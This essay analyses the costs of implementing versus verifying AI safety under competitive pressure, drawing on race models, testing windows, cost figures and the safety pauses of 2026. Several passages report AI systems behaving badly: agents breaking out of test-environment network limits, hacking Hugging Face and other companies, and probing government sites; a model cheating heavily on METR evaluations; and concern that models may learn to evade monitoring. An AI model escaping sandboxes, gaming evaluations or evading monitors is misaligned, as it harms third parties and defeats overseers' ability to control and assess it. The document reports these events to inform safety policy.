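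In one example, danger rises by one unit per period, and the evaluators want to know when it passes 5. Sensitive tests detect this half a period late on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive detect it one and a half periods late, and have just under a 10 per cent chance of missing it by the time danger reaches 10. Bova and colleagues then suppose that nobody has paid for good tests of dangers above 6. The less sensitive tests now have a 40 per cent chance of missing the crossing, and even the sensitive ones have about a 10 per cent chance.

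In the model, competition affects the testing budget. Companies want to release first, so they keep evaluations short and spend less on new tests as the rewards grow. Estimates of danger become more accurate at first, because the well-funded early tests still cover the dangers that AI systems pose. Once systems exceed the range of those tests, the estimates suddenly fall far behind, so someone who judged the tests by their early record would trust them most just before they failed.

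Starting late also makes inadequate testing harder to fix, because evaluators have to build more tests in less time and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

Bova and colleagues assume that competition reduces spending on tests. They base this on earlier race models, including that of Armstrong and colleagues, and on signs such as the limited time that leading labs give outside evaluators. Their simulation therefore shows what would happen if developers neglected tests, but is not independent evidence that they do. It also covers only capability tests, not tests of whether an alignment method worked.

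### What rivals can see

A developer's willingness to wait also depends on what it knows about its rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can race at full speed or practise *pacing*, slowing down so that its capability doesn't get ahead.

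If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of what the other firm does is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a risk of 0.5 per unit of time, and unconditional racing stops being one above 1. If safety advances at three-quarters of top speed, both thresholds halve.

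Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, which gives the race-defusal argument some support. But if the risk grows in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. The firms may then need to coordinate even though safety research is going well.

Pacing becomes harder when firms can't see each other's unreleased models. Suppose each model stays hidden for six months and a firm that paces itself develops at half of top speed. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead equal to three months' work at full speed before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the time models stay hidden is below some maximum.

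That complicates testing, because a long testing period before release can also keep a model hidden for longer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's, could reveal internal progress earlier. A developer could then test for as long as it needed without making its rivals suspect that it was racing. The problem may be worse in practice than in their analysis, because they leave out internal deployment and assume that profits and risks begin only at release.

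*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can permanently stop development but cannot slow it down. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of it too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

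Neither model includes a decision about testing, because safety advances on its own in the first and the only safe choice in the second is to stop. They are relevant to r, the chance in the worked example that a rival arrives first. A developer that can't see its rivals has to guess r, and may skip a test it had time to run.

Publishing a test result can change how fast rivals move. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, gives the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic warned people to protect their systems, but in doing so it also revealed to competitors that it had built a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI expanded its programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools soon afterwards, but Ding says public records aren't enough to establish whether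 the announcement affected OpenAI's plans.

In Ding's model, a lab that has found verifiable evidence of danger can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning helps defenders reduce the risk, but a rival may respond by speeding up its research. Advanced labs find dangerous abilities more often, so the rival takes a warning as a sign of progress. The most advanced labs withhold the most warnings because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up.

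Ding considers a case in which labs are rewarded for publishing evidence of danger. Of the labs that have such evidence, 18 per cent of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. The warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident. If the reward is about twice as large, more labs publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning and the overall risk increases. Without a reward, warnings always reduce the risk if the lab's only reason to publish is to protect itself from a shared accident. Publishing helps its rival, so such a lab does it only when the warning does more good than harm.

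The model includes the cost of validating and reporting a finding, which is part of the cost of verification. But it starts after the evaluation, so a lab in the model can't decide to test less for fear of what it might have to reveal.

Ding also considers letting labs report to defenders in confidence. Suppose a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and so reduces accident risk only two-thirds as much. In the case with the smaller reward, about a third of the advanced labs that report choose this option. The rival then speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, down from 61 per cent, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as without the option.

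## How large the two costs are in practice

Making safety free to implement would remove the danger from the race only if verification were a small enough share of the alignment tax. No AI company has published that share. The available evidence is one researcher's guess about an early model, some academics' bills for running tests, and company announcements about delays. These are in different units, and a developer with plenty of money may still be short of staff or time, so it makes sense to compare the costs of implementation and verification separately in each unit.

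### Money

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost about 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from. He called the guess "pretty rough". It covers the whole development tax, including the software for RLHF. Leike did not estimate the cost of the final human evaluations separately, so the figure may combine implementation and verification costs.

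He also thought that most of the expense did not depend on the model's size, and that a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort to align. To take an invented figure, if GPT-3 cost 10 million dollars to develop, aligning it cost between 500,000 and 2 million dollars. The same work would be between 0.05 and 0.2 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar model. Leike didn't expect the share to fall that far, because a company with a more expensive model has reason to put a larger team on aligning it. He also warned that the techniques of the time would stop working on models whose tasks people struggle to evaluate.

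Developers have not published a comparable figure for their 2025 and 2026 models, but experiments show that the training itself can be tiny. Anthropic's better fix for blackmail used 3 million tokens of text, which would cost 75 dollars for a model to write at an assumed price of 25 dollars per million tokens. The AI agents searching for ways to remove ten faults trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip per attempt. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who designed the experiments, which were surely the larger expense.

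Some safety measures also cost money for as long as a model runs. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors. A rival without this monitoring could run about a fifth more experiments on the same computers. Leike thought even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but he meant a tax that customers notice, and they don't notice what a company spends monitoring its own training runs.

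The cost of testing is easier to find. Testing an agent costs more than testing a chatbot because the agent takes many steps on each task, reading files, running commands and revising its work. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, costs several hundred dollars. A set that also includes images costs more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 for running one agent on eight sets of tasks, and about $46,000 for all 242 runs in its data.

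Longer tests need not cost much more if the model is cheap. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to see how well agents adapt, cost about 50 dollars a run with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. The strongest American models would have cost far more at ordinary prices. Marking with another AI model cost less than 50 dollars for more than 10,000 queries.

These tests mostly measure skill, but an agent uses about as much computing when the tester is looking for misconduct. Bounding a failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials with no failures, which would cost $30,000 at $1 a task, roughly what a SWE-bench Verified task costs. Bounding it at 1 in a million takes 3 million such trials, which would cost $3 million, or $150 million if the tasks were long enough to cost $50 each.

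Anthropic could afford that. It raised 81 billion dollars when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A university group or a small nonprofit could not, and *EarlyEval* warns that even a few dozen ordinary runs put frequent testing out of reach for many practitioners. Expensive tests are therefore a bigger obstacle for outside evaluators than for developers.

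The published figures don't support the view that verification is the larger cost in money. They don't refute it either, because the main expense in testing is usually paying people, and running the model is much cheaper.

### People

A test score is hard to interpret without a *human baseline*, a measure of how well skilled people do on the same tasks. The study that compared AI agents with 28 experienced researchers gave each researcher up to eight hours, so the comparison took at most 224 hours of expert time if each took part once. At an assumed 100 dollars an hour, that would cost up to 22,400 dollars, excluding recruitment and supervision.

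A larger set of tasks is expensive. Suppose evaluators have 100 tasks that each take a skilled person eight hours, and want three people to try each one. That takes 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and costs 240,000 dollars at the same rate. An agent could attempt all 100 tasks for 5,000 dollars, at 50 dollars each. The evaluators can reuse the human baseline for the next model, but once models can do every task in the set, the evaluators need longer tasks and have to pay people to do those.

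Developers need a trial with human subjects to find out whether a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, because much laboratory skill is manual and a written exam cannot measure it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance and compared people who had help from AI models with people who did not. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of the tasks.

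Even a trial of 153 people can miss a fairly large effect. If 10 per cent of unaided novices would succeed, a trial with about 76 people in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 27 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting an improvement to 18 per cent, it would need nearly 600 people in total. These success rates are invented, but in general, halving the effect that researchers want to detect roughly quadruples the number of people they need. This kind of verification therefore costs more when the effect is small, and automated grading can't reduce the number of novices required.

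A trial like this is a capability test, so it doesn't show whether an alignment method worked.

Less information is available about the cost of outside evaluation. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring spent three weeks on it. In a later exercise, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. No price is public for either exercise.

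Anthropic has put far more people on safety work. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A hundred people working for six weeks put in 600 weeks of work, or 200 times what METR's employee spent on the monitoring. The hundred people will do both implementation and verification, in a proportion nobody outside the company knows, so this figure isn't a ratio of one to the other.

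### Calendar time

OpenAI took about nine months to get from GPT-3 to an aligned model. By the time Leike wrote about it, the company could produce "a pretty good model" in three months. Much of the original time had gone into doing things for the first time and debugging each step. A developer saves this time on every later model until the method stops working.

Verification has no similar series of figures. Some of it now takes a day or two, such as the testing by Anthropic's automated attacker, which replaced a bug bounty that had lasted weeks or months. The laboratory trial was far slower. It tested models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026, when developers had newer models. A company that releases a model every few months could not have waited for the results.

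A late result can still be useful. If the trial had shown that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal, developers could reasonably have assumed that stronger models would help at least as much. But a finding of no significant help goes out of date as soon as a more capable model appears. So slow tests are better for justifying precautions than for justifying their removal, and a developer who wants to prove that it can do without a safeguard has to finish testing before a more capable model appears.

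### Protecting a model without proving that it needs protection

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its responsible scaling policy required stronger safeguards, called *AI Safety Level 3* (ASL-3), for any model that could substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included measures to stop the model from helping with such weapons and tighter security to keep anyone from stealing it.

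Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. In its announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, it said that it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, and that a firm answer would require more detailed study. It switched on the safeguards anyway, explaining that its policy allowed it to release a model under a higher standard "than we are sure is needed", and that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

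A little arithmetic shows when this is the sensible choice. Let P be the cost of protecting the model, T the cost of studying whether it needs protection, and q the probability that the study will show it does not. A developer who protects the model at once pays P. One who studies it first pays T, and then still pays P with probability 1 − q. Studying first is cheaper only if

T < qP

If protection costs 10 million dollars and the study has a 50% chance of clearing the model, the study is worth buying if it costs less than 5 million. But if no study can clear the model before the release date, q is zero and a study saves nothing, whatever its price.

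P was also unusually low. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing the safeguards before it had a model that required them, because it expected one soon. By the time Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic had already incurred much of the expense, and it could use the same safeguards on later models. It would have learned little about the next model from a study that cleared Opus 4. The measures against misuse were also narrow, so most customers had little reason to care about them.

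This is the clearest public case in which protecting a model was cheaper than proving that it didn't need protection. Anthropic published no costs, though, so the only evidence is its choice, which it may also have made because a mistake could have been catastrophic. It still had to test whether the safeguards worked and show that Opus 4 didn't need the next level up, ASL-4. It was able to show this, and also that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3. Proving that a model was below a threshold was feasible when it was well below and much harder when it was close.

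Anthropic later had the same trouble with a different threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that one, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It responded with more verification, publishing a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

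OpenAI reached a similar point in August 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cybersecurity abilities, the most serious category in its safety policy. Like Anthropic, it acted as though the model had reached that level, but it didn't have all the protection ready. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of the stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, many of the jobs that used Astra were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. In the formula, P was high because OpenAI had to do the remaining work all at once, and P included the time this took.

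### What the delays of 2026 were for

The two best-known delays of 2026 don't fit well with the idea that verification is always the larger cost. If it were, we would expect companies that slow down to say that they need more time for tests.

OpenAI's slowdown followed the discovery about Astra and an incident in July in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During that time it strengthened the systems in which it trains and tests models, had people attack them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. It said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either.

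Strengthening the systems is implementation, and attacking them is verification. Monitoring is partly both, because it lets staff stop a dangerous run and see how the model behaves. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to do smaller training runs and evaluations first, so that it could check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". That work is mostly verification, and the hold had no announced end. So the two-week pause supports the view that implementation takes more time, but the longer delay is evidence against it.

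Anthropic's delay is a purer case, because nearly all the reported work is implementation. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main purpose was to secure the model's *weights* (the numbers it learns in training) and improve its alignment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, lists the work: finding and repairing security flaws, setting up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, and cleaning the data and practice tasks the model would learn from. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all".

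Not all of the six-week delay belongs to the alignment tax. A company with an unaligned model would also want to protect its weights from theft. Only cleaning data and practice tasks is clearly alignment work, and Anthropic did not say how many of the six weeks that would take. The company also said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and judging that progress requires some checking.

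Announced delays will also make implementation look larger than it is. Anthropic delayed a model it had not started to train, so there was nothing to test yet and the delay was almost certainly for preparation. Verification mostly happens after training, when the public may not know the model exists, and a company can then spend an extra month on testing without announcing a delay.

OpenAI's next pause shows how a check that takes minutes can add to the cost of building safety in, because acting on the result can mean training again. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). According to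 *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, an agent had got past the network restrictions in a test environment on 20 September, and the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more alignment training.

The cost of the second run could count as implementation, because the run applies a better method, or as verification, because OpenAI would not have needed it if the check had found nothing. Every developer that tests seriously will have costs like this, and the category they go in could easily determine which total is larger.

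The companies could still publish much more than they do. For each model, they could give the dates when safety training ended, when staff had a version they could test, when they decided to use it, and when they decided to release it. Those four dates would separate most of the calendar time spent building safety in from the time spent checking it, without revealing how the model works. Staff would be harder to separate, because Anthropic groups alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards together when it describes where it moved people. Even basic dates are often missing. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when its August slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

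## Whether testing is what developers cut under pressure

Companies rarely publish when their testing started or stopped. Most of what outsiders know comes from evaluators' reports, system cards and staff who spoke to journalists. These sources describe many short testing windows, but also missing safeguards, and they give little explanation for either.

### Why testing would go first

Testing comes last, so delays in earlier work reduce the time left for it. Suppose a developer plans ten weeks of training and two weeks of testing before a launch date it has already announced. If training overruns by 10 per cent, half the testing time is lost, even though nobody has decided that testing matters less. A manager could postpone the launch instead, but customers and investors would notice a delay and not a missing week of tests.

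When a developer stops training early, the model is worse and users discover this within days. Cuts to some safety training also show up quickly, since a chatbot that insults people soon embarrasses its maker. But a skipped test does harm only if the model has a fault that the test would have caught, and that fault may take months to appear. Testing also has no natural stopping point, so it is hard to accuse a manager of stopping too soon.

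All of this applies to any developer with a deadline, even one with no rivals. Competition makes it worse because developers lose more by launching late. A short testing window is therefore not enough to show that a race caused it.

### The testing windows on record

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. Later outside testers have usually had much less time. miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, and spot-checked them. The main figures are below. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a group that works on biological risks.

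| Model | Release | Outside tester | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
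| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card and METR's report. The table omits models with no published figure, which may have had more or less testing time. It also covers only outside testers, and a company's own staff can start earlier.

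With those limits, the figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks. UK AISI had Anthropic's models for about a week on two occasions and then for three working days. Most of these periods are shorter than the 20-working-day minimum that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that an evaluator is known to have had for that long before release.

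The best-described case of rushed testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for assessing catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers compressed the risk evaluations into one week to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had set, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

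OpenAI had money for testing but little time. It spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities, and the team rehearsed for weeks so it could start as soon as it had the model. It also had to warn the advisory board that reviews the results to expect limited time. A team member said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team didn't want to repeat it. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

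If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. A developer with a tested alternative loses less when the new version fails, so it has less reason to skip the test or explain away a bad result.

Outside experts had been attacking versions of GPT-4o since early March, about two and a half months before its release. GPT-4o therefore had either one week of testing or ten, depending on which tests one counts. Comparisons between models can easily go wrong in this way, especially when they match one model's whole testing period against a single set of tests for another.

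The best-known claim about shrinking testing windows comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the story to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the days that testers had for o3 with the six months that OpenAI spent on GPT-4. METR, however, worked on o3 for two or three weeks. Both accounts can be true if other groups had less time than METR, but then "months to days" exaggerates the change for some testers.

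### What a short window does to the results

METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little of a two-week window an evaluator may be able to use. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the later version would count as final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. Apart from some results for the early version, everything in the published report dates from after the warning about the bug.

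METR still judged that the model was a modest improvement on GPT-5 and posed little risk of automating AI research or of surviving independently of people. It could do this quickly because it had already studied GPT-5 and was checking whether much had changed. It did not assess the model's alignment, and it relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified. An evaluator with little time can check whether a model follows the trend of earlier models, but has less chance of finding a new kind of problem.

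Sometimes the evaluator reaches no conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar misconduct, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February and reported Apollo's decision in the system card, though readers usually aren't told when a check is missing.

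More testing time wouldn't have solved every problem. METR (2026) had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version, a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. But the model cheated so often that METR couldn't measure its ability. METR estimates how long a software task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither estimate reliable.

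METR was also concerned that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade monitoring. It wrote that this was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", since an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer can therefore weaken a test by restricting what evaluators see, even if it gives them plenty of time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a dispute over such restrictions. The pilot was due to last four months, far longer than any window in the table, but Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed it. The restrictions could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models might act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

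Even so, outsiders are getting more access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this because it was voluntary, but pointed out that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Companies are adding new checks at the height of the race, so competition does not simply reduce verification year after year.

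### How the companies defend shorter tests

OpenAI attributes some of the time saved to automation. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation makes the number of days a poor measure of how much testing took place, since attacks that used to take people weeks can now be automated and finished in a day or two.

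But automation doesn't explain why a developer would leave out a test. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as fine-tuning a model to see how much it could help with biological weapons. These tests need custom data and outside experts. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, says OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required such tests and that it was open about its methods.

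The company also defends testing *checkpoints*, versions of a model that developers save before training is finished. It says they are almost identical to the final models, but a former technical employee called the practice bad. Testing early versions does help, because testers can start while training continues and developers still have time to act on what they find. OpenAI says it used weaknesses in earlier checkpoints of GPT-4o to build new evaluations.

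Whether testing an early version of a model is good enough depends on what the test is for. When METR measures ability, it can leave a margin for further progress. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. At the fastest rate of progress METR thought likely, that figure would rise to about 13 and a half hours in six months, which METR judged still too low for the dangers it was studying. A few more weeks of training would not change that conclusion.

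Tests of a model's inclinations have no comparable margin. Anthropic's fix for blackmail showed that a little training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Training after the last test could presumably make a model worse, and the earlier result would not show it.

Some checking has also moved to after people start using a model. In July 2026 OpenAI described unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed and that staff saw only during limited, monitored internal use. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. Whether a count of the days before release includes this work depends on when the internal use took place. The practice is reasonable as long as the monitoring works and the model can't do much harm before somebody intervenes.

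### What the rules allow when a rival goes ahead

Two companies have written down what they might do if a competitor is less careful. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

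Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge how great the risk had become and press the US government to regulate.

These clauses concern safeguards, so on paper they would loosen implementation when a rival goes ahead. If anything, OpenAI would have to verify more before using its clause, since it would need evidence about the rival's system as well as its own.

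Neither document sets a minimum number of days for testing, so a company can cut testing from four weeks to two without invoking a clause or telling anyone. A company needs special permission to drop a safeguard only because its rules require the safeguard, so the need for permission doesn't mean that testing is better protected.

### Safeguards that developers leave off

Evidence from inside the companies suggests that implementation suffers too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the governance of internal deployment, notes that the model versions companies use internally may have different safeguards and permissions from the ones customers get.

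In September 2026 Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers at GovAI, made a stronger claim. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that models inside the companies often haven't been through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, though he didn't name one. He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release don't represent how they have actually used the model.

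The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said that when its Claude models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

Some of these safeguards were off for a good reason. To measure the most a model could do, evaluators have to remove the protections that would make it refuse, which is why METR asked for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. But switching off refusals doesn't require switching off the monitoring or leaving a route to the internet open. In these incidents, the companies were doing verification but had neglected the implementation that would have made it safe.

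It is harder to say how common the problem is, because Chan and Manning were speaking at a press briefing and didn't present a survey of the companies' practices. In June 2026, METR had found OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use reassuring because it had uncovered several incidents. A few weeks later, news broke of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag. A company may closely monitor its staff's everyday use of a model but barely monitor its test environments.

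OpenAI has also cut back on the search for new safety methods. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024, and the company spread the team's work among other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint that covers testing and much else.

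Customers can't see missing internal safeguards or short testing windows. The public versions of Claude had the monitoring and classifiers that the versions under test lacked. Visibility to outsiders may therefore predict what a company neglects better than the distinction between implementation and verification does. That would also explain why the delays of 2026 went largely into security and monitoring, since the break-ins had made those failures public.

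A cut to one kind of work can also hide a cut to the other. A company that never tests its internal monitoring won't find out that the monitoring is inadequate, so it won't spend anything on improving it. An outsider would see only that the monitoring was poor.

### Whether competition is the reason

Short testing windows are well documented, but much less evidence connects them to competition. The most direct evidence comes from the people who spoke to the Financial Times. They said, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central reported that one person who was testing o3 gave a slightly different reason, which was that OpenAI wanted the technology out sooner because demand for it had grown. A company without rivals would also want to meet demand, but it could make customers wait without losing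 them.

These people were in a good position to know about the pressure, but they were anonymous, they were talking about one company, and they couldn't observe what it would have done without competitors. The effect of competition is also unclear in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI's leaders set a release date and the tests had to fit it, but the published account doesn't establish why they chose that date.

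Developers also release models more often than they used to. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists one evaluation report from 2023 and nine from 2025, six of them in partnership with developers. A company that used to spend four months testing one model a year and now spends one month on each of four would have shortened its testing windows without reducing its total testing time. Each new model may also differ less from the last and so need less study. Competition could still be the underlying cause of the shorter windows if companies release models more often because their rivals do.

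To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar models released under strong and weak competitive pressure. They could check, for example, whether testing windows shrink after a rival announces a launch date. Only about a dozen testing times are public, and they were measured in different ways, so they are too few for this comparison. At least one doesn't fit the idea that pressure shortens testing. GPT-5 had the longest documented window of any recent model, only four months after the Financial Times described OpenAI as rushing to keep up.

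Experiments can control conditions that nobody can control in the industry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

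The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs.

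The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices. The rules of the game may explain why the two risk levels produced similar results. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does wins by half a step, with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. That player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 each if both stay Safe. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the chance of losing everything is about 7 per cent, so the incentive to choose Unsafe once is similar.

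The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. People who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, which Fernández Domingos and Han interpret as fear of losing the race. If that carries over to companies, developers in second and third place are more likely than the leader to cut safety.

The statistics support this less firmly than the title suggests. In the fullest model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant in a version that left out each player's first choice. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the model estimated that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

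The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In the simpler models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. People fear a similar pattern in an AI race, where one company's shortcut gives the others a reason to take their own. But the researchers warn against reading these associations as cause and effect, because every choice depends on the whole history of the game.

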